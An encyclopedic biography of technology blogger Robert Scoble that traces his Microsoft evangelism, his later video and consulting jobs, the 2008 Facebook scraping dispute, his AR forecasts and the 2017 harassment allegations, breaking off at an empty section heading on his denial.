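# Robert Scoble: from Microsoft evangelist to AI curator on X

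## How did Scoble become Microsoft's best-known blogger?

Robert Scoble (born January 18, 1965) is an American technology blogger who, as of December 2026, selects and comments on news about AI and robotics on X (formerly Twitter). He uses X lists, which are sets of accounts whose posts can be read as a separate feed, and the social graph, the record of who follows whom on a network. He made his name with older tools, blogging and RSS. From 2003 to 2006 he was a technology evangelist at Microsoft, paid to win outside developers and customers over to its technology. In those years he also wrote a blog called Scobleizer, which regular readers could follow through an RSS feed, a machine-readable stream of a site's new posts.

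Although Scoble had no executive rank, TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft loses blogging legend Scoble* (2006) described him when he left as often considered Microsoft's third best-known employee, after chairman Bill Gates and chief executive Steve Ballmer.

### Early jobs and the first posts

In the 1980s Scoble helped run a camera store. He said in *Scoble, Robert*, an early 2006 interview on the management writer Tom Peters's website, that 80 percent of his sales there came from customers telling other people about the shop. Much of his advice to companies grew out of that experience, because he saw blogs as a much faster form of word of mouth. He studied journalism at San Jose State University, dropped out in 1993, and went on to work for Fawcette, which published trade magazines for programmers and organized conferences.

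In 2000 he was looking for new trends to put on the program of one of those conferences, and Dave Winer and Dori Smith, two programmers who were already blogging, suggested blogs. He told Edward Cone (2006), in *Robert Scoble*, that he thought the subject was too dull for a conference session, but they talked him into starting a blog. He began on December 15, 2000, with 18 readers.

Before Microsoft, he also worked for the video-hardware company Winnov, Winer's small blogging-software firm UserLand, and the electronics maker NEC. At NEC he did customer support on his blog, where anybody could read the answers. This caught the attention of Lenn Pryor, who led a team of evangelists at Microsoft. According to Cone, a Microsoft executive who read Scobleizer suggested that he work there. He accepted a job in 2003.

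### Searching for "Microsoft sucks"

At Microsoft, Scoble routinely searched for blog posts containing the word "Microsoft," using new blog-search engines that could find a post within about an hour of its publication. He told the interviewer on Peters's site that "Microsoft sucks" was a fun phrase to search. When he found a complaint, he linked to it from his own blog, commented on it or emailed its author, even if the author had no readers.

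Then he passed the complaint to whoever was responsible. He gave Cone the example of Dean Hachamovitch of the Internet Explorer team. Scoble would email him about an unhappy user and ask what the team was going to do. Hachamovitch would often reply on a blog, explaining the team's plans for security, crashes or page-styling standards. Scoble argued that even telling a customer a fix was a year away showed that Microsoft was listening, which people did not expect from a large company.

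*Scoble hired to keep you from looking at Microsoft's dark side?* (Scoble, 2005), a blog post from that December, illustrates his method. In it, Scoble collected four requests from other bloggers. One wanted Microsoft to loosen the nondisclosure agreements around the next version of Office, and Scoble promised to talk to the team. Another was worried about copy protection, and Scoble told him he would quit if Microsoft ever planted a code that let it shut off a customer's software.

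He handled bad news about the company the same way, linking to it at once and then meeting executives to work out a response. Internet News' *Entering the Corposphere* (2005) reported from a business conference that he did this because, once he had admitted seeing the news, bloggers could no longer claim to have found something Microsoft did not want to discuss.

It is hard to establish how much any of this changed the products, because nearly all the testimony is Scoble's. He told Cone he thought it had helped. His most concrete example was OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. The OneNote team told him it had built features that readers had requested on the team's own blog, so the credit is only partly his.

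Scoble's freedom had unwritten limits. Edward Cone (2003), in *Microsofts Blog*, found that Ballmer and Scoble's boss, the senior vice-president Eric Rudder, backed employee blogs, while Scoble felt that some other people were "sort of tolerating it." Lawyers worried about what he might give away. He was supposed to check with the press office before giving interviews, even though he published unedited thoughts every day. He also knew that he could be fired for posting an unreleased copy of Longhorn, the next version of Windows. As he was leaving Microsoft, he admitted in eWeek's *Scoble* (2006) that he had always talked to reporters anyway, and that this had scared him in his first year. He also recalled telling Ballmer that his leadership on a gay rights bill "wasnt good." Scoble said Ballmer changed his mind within a week, but did not claim to have caused the change.

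Jeff Sandquist (2007), in *Wired Magazine Article on Channel 9*, a Microsoft manager who worked on the company's community projects, gave the employee guideline on blogging in three words: "Don't be stupid." Scoble's own rules ran longer. His Corporate Weblog Manifesto had 20 points for people who blog about their employer, and the marketing writer Seth Godin's site ChangeThis turned it into a PDF. Debbie Weil, in *Scoble's corporate blogging policy*, recommended it to companies that wanted a model, and picked out four of the points:

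- Use a human voice.
- Have a thick skin.
- Acknowledge a mistake, fast.
- Don't write while unhappy or while your life is in turmoil.

It was his most-linked post, with 280 links by his count in December 2005. He would need the rule about mistakes.

### Two arguments over China

In June 2005 bloggers discovered that MSN Spaces, Microsoft's free blogging service, was blocking words such as "democracy" from the titles of Chinese blogs. Scoble defended the filter. Judging by his Chinese critics' replies, he seems to have argued partly that Chinese people he had met were critical of American-style democracy. Global Voices' *Chinese bloggers on censorship, MSN, etc* (2005) translated several of these critics. Doubleaf, who blogged from Beijing, found it ridiculous to conclude from such meetings that the Chinese were against free speech, and pointed out that "freedom" and "democracy" both appear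 in China's constitution. Hopesome, in Fujian, wrote that no Chinese law banned the words. About a week after his first post Scoble retracted it, calling it "one of the more boneheaded things I've done."

In the second, more serious argument, Scoble attacked his own employer. On December 30, 2005, MSN shut down the blog of Zhao Jing, a research assistant at the New York Times's Beijing bureau who wrote as Michael Anti. According to CECC's *Microsoft Censors Internet Writer at Chinese Government's Request* (2006), an account by a US government commission on China, the authorities had requested this through a Microsoft affiliate in Shanghai. Scoble distinguished filtering words by algorithm from erasing a writer's entire work. Addressing his colleagues at MSN, he wrote that he did not agree with their "being used as a state-run thug." He offered Zhao an uncensored guest blog on Scobleizer,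 a detail that Opinio Juris' *Microsoft Defends Censorship of Political Speech in China* (2006) quoted with approval. Ethan Zuckerman's *MSN in China and censorship of the Chinese blogosphere* (2006) noted at the time that Scoble had also contacted the executive in charge of MSN Spaces.

In an exchange recorded in MediaPost's *Microsoft Blogger Condemns Company For Censorship*, Dare Obasanjo, who identified himself as a member of the Spaces team, objected in the comments that Scoble knew people there and could have asked for the facts before posting. It was a fair point, and Scoble conceded that MSN might turn out to be innocent. Within days, he had backtracked and seemed more understanding of the company, according to Writers Write's *Microsoft Defends Blocking Zhao Jing's Blog* (2006).

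Microsoft then changed its policy so that it would block a disputed blog only in the country that objected. TechSpot's *Microsoft revises policy on shutting down blogs* attributed the change to the public backlash, which included many people besides Scoble. The episode shows that an employee could publicly call part of Microsoft a thug in January and still have his job in June.

### Channel 9

Writing his blog, Scobleizer, was not strictly part of Scoble's paid job at Microsoft. In March 2006, he told readers of *Seven rules for corporate blogging*, a post by the business writer Nicholas Carr on Rough Type, that he was paid to look after customers who got in touch and to make videos for Channel 9.

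Channel 9 was a Microsoft website for software developers that opened in April 2004. It was named after the audio channel that let United Airlines passengers listen to the cockpit. Pryor had been afraid of flying until a pilot told him about the channel, and he thought developers who were nervous about Microsoft might be calmer if they could hear its engineers talk. *Tune in to Channel 9*, a column in Microsoft's MSDN Magazine, credits the idea to five evangelists with Pryor as team leader. The idea arose at Microsoft's 2003 conference for professional developers. Microsoft (2011) gives Sandquist a larger role. He spent the evenings of that conference reading blogs in his hotel room, and kept finding posts by visitors who were surprised to have met a Microsoft employee and recognized a fellow geek. He wanted that to happen every day, and his manager let him try.

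Neither account mentions Scoble, but ClickZ's *Scoble Exits Microsoft* credits him with leading the site's development. The company's versions are more detailed, and the magazine column dates from the site's early days, so ClickZ probably mistakenly assumed Scoble was in charge because he was the site's most familiar interviewer.

Scoble walked into engineers' offices with a $700 camcorder, no lights and no makeup, and got them talking about what they were building. He interviewed more than 700 employees this way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft Blogger Headed for Start-Up*. No lawyer or press officer came along, which he told eWeek was his biggest surprise about working at Microsoft. One of the site's first videos featured Bill Hill, who ran Microsoft's advanced reading group, on why it is wrong to type two spaces after a period. The team also built forums, a wiki where customers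 could enter requests for the next Internet Explorer, and an RSS feed for every registered user and discussion thread.

The team also published a doctrine. When the site opened, Microsoft's *Channel 9* reproduced the first item, which was that Channel 9 was about conversation in "an honest and human voice" and was "not a marketing tool, not a PR tool, not a lead generation tool."

Some of Microsoft's marketing and PR staff did not take this well. Fred Vogelstein described their reaction in Wired magazine in 2007, and Microsoft's *Wired*, a page on the company's own site, reprints the opening of his article. A marketing executive in the Windows division demanded a meeting with Pryor's vice president. An attorney told Pryor that a video contained false information and asked whether he realized that shareholders could sue. Sandquist disputed this account, saying that Wired had tried "to invent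 tension that really wasn't there" and that Microsoft's openness went back to the employees who had answered questions on CompuServe, an early online service. He may well be right about the longer history, but he does not address the particular messages Vogelstein quotes.

The doctrine did not hold up so well either. While reporting the story, Vogelstein accidentally received the file that Microsoft and its outside PR agency kept on him. The file showed that they had been working for about six months to get Wired to write about Channel 9, as PR Watch's *More Transparency Than Microsoft Bargained For* recounts. By then, at least, Microsoft's PR people were treating Channel 9 as a PR asset.

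Most of the traffic figures from Scoble's time are his own. He reported 2.8 million unique visitors for one month in early 2006 and 3.5 million for May, a number that Internet News' *Will Scoble’s Fans Go With Him?* identified as his measurement. ClickZ gave a figure of over three million a month without stating a source. Microsoft later claimed 20,000 people at the launch and more than six million visitors a month in 2011, which makes his numbers believable but doesn't confirm them. The blog was much smaller, with 10,000 to 30,000 readers a day by his estimate. Sources ranked it differently in June 2006. TechCentral.ie had it 22nd on the blog-search engine Technorati, while a press release from PodTech (2006), the startup that had just hired him, had it in the top ten.

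### A human face, or a marketing tool?

The Economist profiled Scoble in February 2005 under the title "Chief humanising officer." It called him a minor celebrity among geeks and judged that he had made Microsoft look "marginally but noticeably less evil," above all to independent software developers, after many conventional PR people had failed for years. That judgment was a journalist's impression. Scoble had emails from readers who said they had changed their minds about Microsoft, but neither he nor The Economist offered anything like a survey.

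Jim Fawcette, Scoble's former boss, accepted that the blog worked but criticized how it worked. In late 2005 he described an internal blog by "a paid PR person" as astroturfing, the practice of faking spontaneous public opinion. He argued that the mild criticism on such a blog relieved pressure and distracted readers from harsher critics, such as the anonymous employee who wrote Mini-Microsoft. Fawcette did not name the blogger, but Scoble recognized himself.

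Scoble replied that he did not work in the PR department and that his written goals did not mention diverting attention from bad publicity. He had been among the first to link to Mini-Microsoft, and every employee he met on a visit to Microsoft Ireland told him they read it. A well-known attack on Microsoft by the programmer Joel Spolsky had 695 links, while the manifesto had 280. If his task was to hide the critics, he said, he was "failing miserably."

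This refutes the idea that he kept anyone from reading the critics, but it is a weaker answer to the claim that he acted as a pressure valve. Cone had described him in 2003 as part of the Windows marketing team, so only his department separated him from PR. In early 2006 he himself called his shaky, unpolished videos "anti-marketing marketing." He said he linked to bad news because doing so left bloggers unable to accuse Microsoft of hiding something, which is close to what Fawcette had accused him of. Scoble seems to have been both sincere and useful to Microsoft, and he would have been much less useful if readers had thought him insincere.

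Carr, by contrast, thought Scoble had become a liability, a "bully in the blogosphere" who had called journalists incompetent and jerks just as Microsoft was trying to shed its own reputation for bullying. His first rule for companies considering a blog was not to start one, because the only evidence that blogs improved business results was a few anecdotes. Scoble admitted in the comments that he had been out of line that weekend. He wrote that blogging was self-indulgent and that he had been doing it before Microsoft hired him. But when Carr asked whether he was a corporate blogger or a private person who wrote about his employer, Scoble answered "both," and added, "my blog really isn't my own anymore."

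### Leaving Microsoft

On June 10, 2006, Tom Foremski broke the news that Scoble was going to PodTech, a podcasting company in Silicon Valley. Silicon Valley Watcher's *Microsoft's top blogger Robert Scoble is leaving* (2006) gave an unflattering account of how Microsoft had treated him. Foremski wrote that Scoble had sometimes voiced frustration and was unhappy with his pay, and that many colleagues resented his prominence. Until the past year, Scoble had had no travel budget, so he often shared hotel rooms and used vacation days to speak at blogging conferences.

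Scoble replied the same day with a post called "Correcting the Record about Microsoft." BetaNews' *Robert Scoble Leaving Microsoft* (2006) quoted passages in which he wrote that he was not frustrated and never had been. He said he had never had more opportunities and was due to spend a day with Gates later that month. He called Microsoft "the best big company in the world" and said its 3,000 other bloggers were "not having the plug pulled on them." CRN's *Scoble To Exit Microsoft* (2006) noted that he also denied that the company had put any pressure on him over his negative remarks.

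Scoble's comments to reporters over the next few days partly reconcile the two versions. He wanted to live near his family and friends in Silicon Valley again. He also told Internet News that everything at Microsoft served its own platforms, which made it hard for him to experiment with anyone else's. The Los Angeles Times reported that he had been earning less than $100,000. PodTech was offering more, plus stock options that could make him wealthy if the company succeeded. None of this proves that he was unhappy, but Foremski's point about pay looks sound. Scoble's last day at Microsoft was June 28, 2006.

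## What did he do in the ten years after Microsoft?

A few months before Scoble left Microsoft, Wiley published *Naked Conversations*, a book about business blogging that he had written with Shel Israel, a consultant who had helped launch PowerPoint. Over the next ten years he worked for a podcasting startup, a magazine publisher and a web-hosting company. At all three he filmed relaxed interviews with people who built technology, much as he had for Channel 9.

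### Naked Conversations

Scoble and Israel argued that people had always talked about companies behind their backs, and that blogging let companies join in. In the interview on Tom Peters's site, *Scoble, Robert*, Scoble said a publicist used to need only about 14 journalists to get a story out. He said an unknown person could now reach the front page of the New York Times within two days, so companies had to pay attention to everybody.

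He liked to explain the commercial benefit of blogging with plumbers. If one Seattle plumber posts only press releases while a rival posts pictures of how to fix a leaking pipe, people will link to the rival. Search engines rank pages by the links to them, so the rival comes up first when somebody needs a plumber, and already looks like an expert. Lawyers told Scoble they couldn't blog like this because clients paid $300 an hour for what they knew. He thought giving some of it away would bring them more clients.

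The two authors interviewed 188 companies and used more than 50 cases, ranging from General Motors to a coffee shop in Pittsburgh and an English tailor. One chapter covers people who shouldn't blog, such as employers who mistreat their staff. But the two sought out companies that blogged, so their interviews are a poor guide to how often a blog makes no difference.

By 2008 Scoble was less impressed with what companies had done. He told Cone (2008), in *Robert Scoble on Corporate Blogging*, that some corporate blogs were just "new, friendly, cuddly press releases." He advised corporate bloggers to become authorities on their whole market, including their competitors. He praised Ryan Stewart of Adobe, who also wrote about Microsoft's Silverlight, because Stewart was "not just pitching me." This is good advice for a blogger, but it requires an employer as tolerant as Microsoft had been.

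### PodTech

In October 2006 Cone questioned Scoble's approach, asking what happens to a company when its blogger becomes a star and then leaves. PodTech's founder, John Furrier, benefited when Scoble left Microsoft to join him. Tom Foremski, among the first to report the move, wrote in Silicon Valley Watcher's *Podtech.net* that Furrier had acquired "the largest brand in the blogosphere" and had a Cheshire Cat grin.

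Scoble became vice president of media development and made the ScobleShow, a series of casual video interviews. On top of his salary he had stock options, which he described to the Los Angeles Times as "quite aggressive."

PodTech produced podcasts and videos about technology, sponsored by large technology companies. It listed Intel, Yahoo and the disk-drive maker Seagate among its clients when it hired Scoble. By 2007 it had 40 staff and 36 customers, and Foremski reported that it wanted to become the YouTube of Silicon Valley. It also had a less publicized business helping big companies make their own videos. VentureBeat's *PodTech purchased by ViewPartners, ending a bloody story* reported that this business was profitable and that PodTech had expected $7 million in revenue for 2007.

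Investors put $5.5 million into PodTech in 2006 and another $2 million the next year. They then seem to have wanted a blog network, while early employees wanted something else. Furrier stepped down as chief executive in August 2007, and Jeremiah Owyang, the company's online-marketing expert, left at about the same time. When reports of Scoble's departure appeared that December, Tubefilter's *The Last Days of PodTech?* (2007) said that without him the company would have little regular content of interest outside Silicon Valley.

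Scoble left PodTech in January 2008. That July, a Los Angeles company called ViewPartner bought it. VentureBeat reported a price of less than $500,000, while Mathew Ingram put the price of the assets at $500,000. At either price, Scoble's options were almost certainly worthless.

Scoble published his lessons on FriendFeed, a site that gathered people's posts from several social networks, and Ingram reproduced them. Scoble wrote that a company needs a story and should fire anyone who won't get behind it. He thought the people who bring in revenue should run the company, and that engineers must give the media team good measurements, because "only things that are measured ever get improved." He also advised firing idiots quickly, which PodTech had failed to do, "even if you count me as one of the idiots."

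He apologized for his part but kept the worst stories to himself because telling them would damage relationships. His lessons are nearly all about management, and a couple of them amount to advice to listen to stars like him. He said less about whether enough people wanted to watch the videos.

### Locked out of Facebook

In September 2007, while still at PodTech, Scoble helped write "A Bill of Rights for Users of the Social Web." His co-authors included Joseph Smarr, the chief platform architect at Plaxo, which synchronized people's address books across different programs. They declared that users owned their profile data and their lists of connections, and should be free to take them elsewhere. The following month Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, agreed that data portability was the goal but would not set a date.

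Facebook withheld email addresses from its official interface for outside programs and displayed them on its pages as images so that software could not easily copy them. Plaxo therefore wrote a script that paged through a user's friends, collected their names and birthdays, and used character recognition to read the email addresses. It gave the script to about a dozen testers under a nondisclosure agreement. Plaxo did not tell Facebook, according to *Facebook Welcomes Back Scoble* (Boulton, 2008).

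Scoble was one of the testers. He had 5,000 Facebook friends, the maximum, and wanted them all in his Microsoft Outlook address book. The script went through the 5,000 and found that about 1,800 already used Plaxo.

Facebook's servers detected how fast he was opening pages and disabled his account on January 2 or 3, 2008 (reports differ). Facebook warned him that automated scripts violated its terms and potentially federal and state laws, in a notice that Jill (2008) quoted from Scoble's blog in *facebook protects us from having our data scraped*. "If I was your friend, I turned gray," Scoble later told MIT Technology Review in *Who Owns Your Friends?* (2008).

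Scoble blogged about being locked out of Facebook, hundreds of other bloggers took up his cause, and he joined a group campaigning for data portability. Facebook let him back in on January 3, after he promised not to run that script or any like it. *Facebook and Plaxo in data portability tussle* (2008) reports that the transfer to Plaxo had worked by then.

Scoble's supporters thought people should not have to rebuild their address books every time they joined a new site. Jimmy Wales, co-founder of the wiki company Wikia, told Boulton (*Who Owns Your Social Data?*, 2008) that users should be wary of services that tried to lock them in. Smarr added that Facebook itself pulled contacts out of Gmail and Hotmail "a zillion times a day." Some bloggers' readers compared friending someone to handing over a business card, which the recipient can copy into any address book.

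Owyang, Scoble's former colleague at PodTech, was one of the 5,000. He wrote in Web Strategist's *A Q&A discussion with Plaxo’s Joseph Smarr and John McCrea* that neither Scoble nor Plaxo had the right to take his details without his explicit consent. Dave Morin of Facebook told MIT Technology Review that Scoble's friends had let him see their information, but had not let him move it somewhere they could no longer control it or cut off his access.

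Scoble's weakest defense was that the script had collected only names, email addresses and birthdays, and "no personal information." Nicholas Carr asked on Rough Type how those were not personal, since anybody who had all three could practically impersonate you. Social Media Today's *Facebook, Scoble, manifestos and European privacy law* pointed out that European law counts all three as personal data. Carr also criticized Facebook for scraping other companies' data when that suited its business.

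While others argued about who owned the data, the computer scientist Edward Felten called ownership "a lousy way to think about this issue" in Princeton CITP's *Scoble/Facebook Incident*. He argued that nobody owns the fact that two people are friends, but that Scoble, his friends and Facebook all had interests in how it was used, and that those interests had to be balanced.

Even on the ownership view, Scoble's own Bill of Rights was a problem for him. Paul Jacobson reprinted it and suggested that Scoble and Smarr "eat a little of their own dogfood." The document gave Scoble a right to his list of connections, but it also gave each of his friends control over whether and how their profile data was shared. About 3,200 of those friends were not on Plaxo. Owyang asked only for a chance to opt in, and granting that would have left most of the case for portability intact.

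In May 2008, Facebook introduced its own solution, Facebook Connect, which let people use their Facebook identity and friends on other sites but kept the data under Facebook's control.

### A year at Fast Company

The publisher of the business magazine Fast Company then hired Scoble to build a video site, FastCompany.tv. According to Social Media Today, the site was due to open on March 3, 2008, and he hoped to add at least five channels that year. The publisher would also sell advertising on Scobleizer, which until then had carried only banners for his book.

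The speaker directory ExpertFile names two shows from this period. FastCompany Live was "a show done totally on cell phones," and ScobleizerTV carried interviews.

Scoble's show at Fast Company lasted a year. The Next Web's *Robert Scoble, The Scobleizer, to leave Fast Company* (2009) reported that he seemed to be leaving because the site's sponsor, Seagate, had decided not to renew its contract during the recession. Seagate had also been a PodTech client, and The Next Web's favorites among his videos included a tour of its drive factory in China. Scoble could interview whomever he liked, but he still depended on money from companies he covered.

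### Rackspace and Building 43

His next employer, the San Antonio web-hosting company Rackspace, was also one he had covered. According to Laughing Squid, he had interviewed its leaders, including Lew Moorman, for ScobleizerTV about moving 1,400 employees into a shopping mall. Rackspace hired Scoble in March 2009, and his producer, Rocky Barbanica, went with him. Moorman, by then the company's president, predicted that Scoble would "praise our competitors and point out our missteps."

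Their project was Building 43, a website that opened on June 12, 2009. Scoble named it after the buildings numbered 43 at Google and Microsoft. It was meant to show small businesses what they were missing by not using social networks and up-to-date websites. Needle (2009) reported in *What's Inside Scoble's Building 43?* that the opening material would include a video of Zuckerberg talking to his father about the father's dental practice. The site had no advertising at first, and anyone could republish its content. The Next Web reviewed it in *Scoble’s Building 43. Underwhelming but not without ambition* (2009).

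Rackspace, the hosting company that paid for this, told Needle it hoped to attract new customers, especially small businesses. In *Scoble Joins Rackspace to Lay Foundation for Building 43*, the blogger Louis Gray (2009) thought the interviews would make Rackspace better known for innovation, and that some of the startups Scoble filmed might become its customers. Scoble stressed what he would learn, telling Tech Monitor that he would bring back ideas from the people he met: "Think of it as R&D." If Rackspace knew early what new kinds of websites needed, it could design its services to suit them.

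A hosting company also had a defensive reason to want somebody like him. Data Center Knowledge noted that customers had begun discussing hosting failures on Twitter, where a company could lose its reputation in hours. These benefits are all plausible, but they are predictions made in 2009, mostly by Scoble, his employer and people who liked him.

Rackspace seems to have kept its part of the agreement. In 2010, HuffPost described Scoble as a full-time employee who had the money and editorial freedom to travel the world making videos, and who also served as the company's "ambassador." He later became its startup liaison officer and then its futurist.

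It is unclear how many startups Scoble interviewed for Rackspace. Krigsman (2014), in *Robert Scoble, Startup Liaison Officer, Rackspace*, credited him with interviewing "thousands of executives and technology innovators," but the description reads like a publicity biography and doesn't separate his work at Rackspace from his earlier jobs. Scoble stayed at Rackspace for seven years, longer than anywhere else in this period, and left in 2016 for the virtual-reality company UploadVR.

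### Age of Context

While at Rackspace he wrote a second book with Israel, *Age of Context*, which they published themselves in September 2013. They argued that mobile devices, social media, big data, sensors and location services were converging, and that together they would let machines understand a person's situation and act on it. Microsoft's *Age of Context* gives one of their examples, a device that wakes you early because it has snowed overnight.

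Goodreads' *Age of Context Quotes* recounts how Scoble posted on Highlight, a location-sharing app, that he was going to Bloomingdale's in New York for a particular brand of jeans. A sales assistant saw the post, recognized him from his profile photo as he walked in, and led him to the jeans.

According to Laughing Squid's *Age of Context*, Scoble and Israel thought it was too late to lament the loss of privacy, but the right time to demand options for getting some of it back. That position is closer to what Owyang had wanted in 2008 than to what Scoble had done. But the jeans story is an easy case, because Scoble had announced where he was going and what he wanted to buy. It is harder to decide what to do about information that a device collects on people who have announced nothing.

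### Google Glass in the shower

Scoble and Israel had in mind devices like Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small display and a camera. In April 2013 Scoble received one of the $1,500 test units. TheBlaze's *How Good Are Google's Futuristic Glasses?* (2013) quoted him as saying, "I will never live a day of my life from now on without it."

Later that month he posted a photo of himself in the shower, apparently naked and wearing Google Glass. People had doubted his claim that the device had survived a rainstorm. He told ABC News (*Google Glass Takes On Shower Test*, 2013) that he had staged the photo to show that the device could withstand water.

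Most people who saw the photo of Scoble showering with Google Glass did not come away thinking about the device's water resistance. BuzzFeed News' *This Photo Of A Man Showering With Google Glass Will Haunt You* (2013) called him "an indiscriminate evangelist" but saw some use in him, because his complete devotion to a new product showed where its makers' vision would lead. Fortune's *This is not the brand ambassador Google is looking for* (2013) was optimistic about Glass but thought the photo would not help Google sell it. Foremski was kinder in Silicon Valley Watcher's *Robert Scoble's Naked Enthusiasm*, praising Scoble's sincerity and recalling that he and Israel had posed apparently naked to promote *Naked Conversations*.

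Google withdrew the consumer version two years later. Business Insider blamed the battery life, privacy worries and a reputation for being uncool, and said it was hard to know how much the photo had contributed to that reputation. Google co-founder Larry Page told Scoble that he "didn't appreciate" the photo. In 2016, when Snap released its camera glasses, Spectacles, Scoble put on a pair and struck the same pose.

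## Why did he leave the Transformation Group in 2017, and what came next?

Scoble resigned from the Transformation Group in October 2017, days after women publicly accused him of sexual harassment and assault. He apologized at first, then denied the accusations. He had spent about seven months at the consulting firm, which he founded with Shel Israel that year. It advised companies on augmented reality (AR), which places digital images over the user's view of the real world, usually through glasses or a headset.

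### From Rackspace to UploadVR

Scoble had followed AR for years before he made it his job. In 2011 a German company, Metaio, showed him virtual monsters on the sides of skyscrapers, he recalled in CXOTalk's *Augmented Reality and Artificial Intelligence* (2017). While at Rackspace, where he said managers had asked him to "just go see the future," he tried AR glasses from Meta, a startup unrelated to Facebook's current owner. Voices of VR titled its interview with him from that time *Robert Scoble’s Mind was Blown by the Meta AR Glasses*.

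His last day at Rackspace was April 4, 2016, and he then became entrepreneur in residence at UploadVR in San Francisco. He planned to make the same kinds of videos and blog posts as before, now about AR and virtual reality (VR), and did not know whether he would eventually start a company, according to GamesBeat's *Robert Scoble leaving Rackspace for UploadVR to explore augmented and virtual reality*. By UploadVR's count, his Facebook following had grown from about 13,000 to 672,000 during his years at Rackspace.

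In 2017 Scoble told LSE Business Review that he was neither a coder nor a scientist, and that his goal in life was "to have a front-row seat on the future."

### The Fourth Transformation

In December 2016 Scoble and Israel published their third book together, *The Fourth Transformation*, based on two years of research and about 400 interviews, according to Goodreads. The first three transformations were the text-based personal computer, the mouse and graphical screen, and the touchscreen phone. In the fourth, people would replace their phones with glasses controlled by voice and eye movements. The glasses would show three-dimensional images fixed to real objects, which Scoble and Israel called mixed reality. Bernoff, the book's editor, wrote in *The Fourth Transformation is your VR wake-up call* that the missing link was technology from Eyefluence, a startup that let wearers select things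 by looking at them. Google bought the startup just as Scoble and Israel were finishing the book.

The book's subtitle promised that AR and AI would "change everything," and Scoble explained to CXOTalk why the glasses needed AI. Their sensors first build a 3D map of the room while tracking their own position in it, a technique called SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping). The map contains flat surfaces but doesn't identify them. AI then recognizes one as the floor and another as a table, so that a virtual assistant can stand on the table. Self-driving cars interpret a street in a similar way, and Scoble expected Google to reuse its cars' data in glasses.

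The dates have not. Lasica (2016), in *‘Fourth Transformation’ book review*, listed several of the book's forecasts:

- By 2025, more people would use mixed-reality glasses in everyday life than mobile devices.
- By 2025, shoppers would overwhelmingly wear headsets, and "only the elderly" would still use phones.
- By 2025, self-driving cars would outnumber cars with human drivers, or come close.
- Within five years, films not made for VR would be a minor category, like documentaries.

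None of these predictions came true on time. In 2025, the Ray-Ban smart glasses from Facebook's owner, Meta, had sold over a million units, with a goal of five million by the end of the year, according to Double Tap's *Robert Scoble Talks Wearables In 2025*. By comparison, nearly two billion people already used smartphones when the book came out.

Lasica gave the book five stars but doubted the forecasts about films and cars. He also wished the authors had admitted they were wrong to predict in *Age of Context* that Google would sell at least 100 million of the short-lived Google Glass by 2016 to 2018.

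Scoble was bolder in person. At a San Francisco conference in November 2016, he told the audience that within two years "everybody in this room will be wearing a glass." A few minutes later, he shortened this to 12 months. When he and Israel appeared on stage with AR Insider (2017) the following February, the forecast was for a decade-long shift in three waves, with glasses replacing phones only in the last.

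Early in 2017 he also reported that Apple and the optics company Carl Zeiss would release AR glasses that year, and he insisted that his sources came from "the highest level" of Apple, according to PhoneArena's *More talk surfaces about a 2017 launch of AR glasses from Apple* (2017). By April he expected the glasses within two years, but he still thought Apple would announce a large AR strategy by the end of September. Apple did push into AR in 2017, with software for phones, but its first headset, the $3,500 Vision Pro, didn't go on sale until 2024. Scoble was right that Apple was serious about AR, but a company that had planned around his dates would have been years early. Bernoff had called the book's timeline "a tad too aggressive," which understated the problem.

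### What the Transformation Group sold

The dates mattered because Scoble and Israel were selling advice based on them. According to CXOTalk's *Robert Scoble, Transformation Group, LLC*, they developed the Transformation Group at Upload, the company behind UploadVR. They founded it in March 2017.

Scoble and Israel planned to sell mainly to large consumer brands. Transformation Group's *Products & Services* describes the usual process. The two would spend a day or two with a company's executives, often one at a time, to find out how much they understood about mixed reality. They would then design a half-day workshop based on what they learned, and afterward write a strategy. The strategy might recommend other vendors, often from the firm's own list of affiliates. Clients could also pay a monthly fee for continuing advice, and the firm offered help to young startups.

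The Transformation Group planned its first webinar, "After the Boom," for late June 2017. The title referred to the boom that Scoble and Israel expected Apple's developer conference to set off that month.

Israel told CXOTalk that he didn't think many senior people at big brands were "feeling the great pain of an unfulfilled demand" for mixed reality, so the firm had to persuade them that they would soon need it. Scoble advised companies to buy VR headsets at once so their staff could learn to think in 3D. He also told them to hire developers who knew Unity, a program for building 3D games and apps, because he thought those developers would cost three times as much in a year.

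Some of his advice did not depend on the timing. He suggested that brands have a diverse group check their virtual worlds for cultural mistakes, much as they would test software for bugs.

Scoble had made overconfident forecasts long before he had a consultancy, so there is little reason to think he invented these to win clients, though predicting early dates was good for business. It is unclear how much business the firm had, since its list of services includes no client names and Scoble had left by the autumn.

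### October 2017

On October 19, 2017, the technology journalist Quinn Norton published a post on Medium accusing Scoble of groping her at Foo Camp, a hacker conference, in the early 2010s. Many women were speaking publicly about sexual harassment that month, after reports of abuse by the film producer Harvey Weinstein.

The same day, Michelle Greer, who had worked with Scoble at Rackspace, accused him in BuzzFeed News' *Another Woman Has Accused Robert Scoble of Sexual Harassment* of groping her at a technology conference in February 2010. Part of her job had been to produce material for Building 43. She said that she was afraid of him afterward and tried to move to another team, and that Rackspace let her go after her work suffered. She told human resources only at her exit interview, and said she hadn't gone earlier because Scoble had "the bigger megaphone."

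Scoble told BuzzFeed News that what happened with Greer "happened with my boss" and "other women in the room," apparently meaning that they were present. He declined to comment further.

Scoble said he had sought help for a drinking problem in 2015. Gizmodo Australia recounted that more women then said he had harassed them since then. Two of them spoke to TechCrunch, which published its report on October 20. A third replied publicly to Norton's post, alleging that he had propositioned her about a year and a half earlier.

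Scoble apologized on Facebook that Friday, writing that he was "deeply sorry to the people I've caused pain to" (Shafrir, *Robert Scoble Resigns From His Consulting Company*). He also wrote that apologies "don't erase the wrongs of the past or the present" (The Financial Express, *Tech expert Scoble apologises after facing multiple harassment allegations*, 2017) and mentioned his efforts to improve, "including getting sober more than two years ago" (The Next Web, *Robert Scoble apologizes for sexual misconduct, for what that's worth*, 2017). The women who came forward after Norton and Greer disputed that his behavior had changed.

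The VR/AR Association, an industry group, removed him from its board of advisors the same day and said it did not condone harassment of any kind.

On Sunday, October 22, Israel announced on Facebook that Scoble had resigned from the Transformation Group, effective immediately, and would cancel his public activities for the rest of the year. Israel wrote that the accusations had surprised him and that he had never seen Scoble behave inappropriately toward women. Israel would run the firm alone.

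In a statement quoted by The Register's *Slimy Scoble signs off from job, seeks seclusion and treatment* (2017), Israel tied the resignation to the "recent revelations" and said Scoble had confirmed they were "for the most part true."

### The denial

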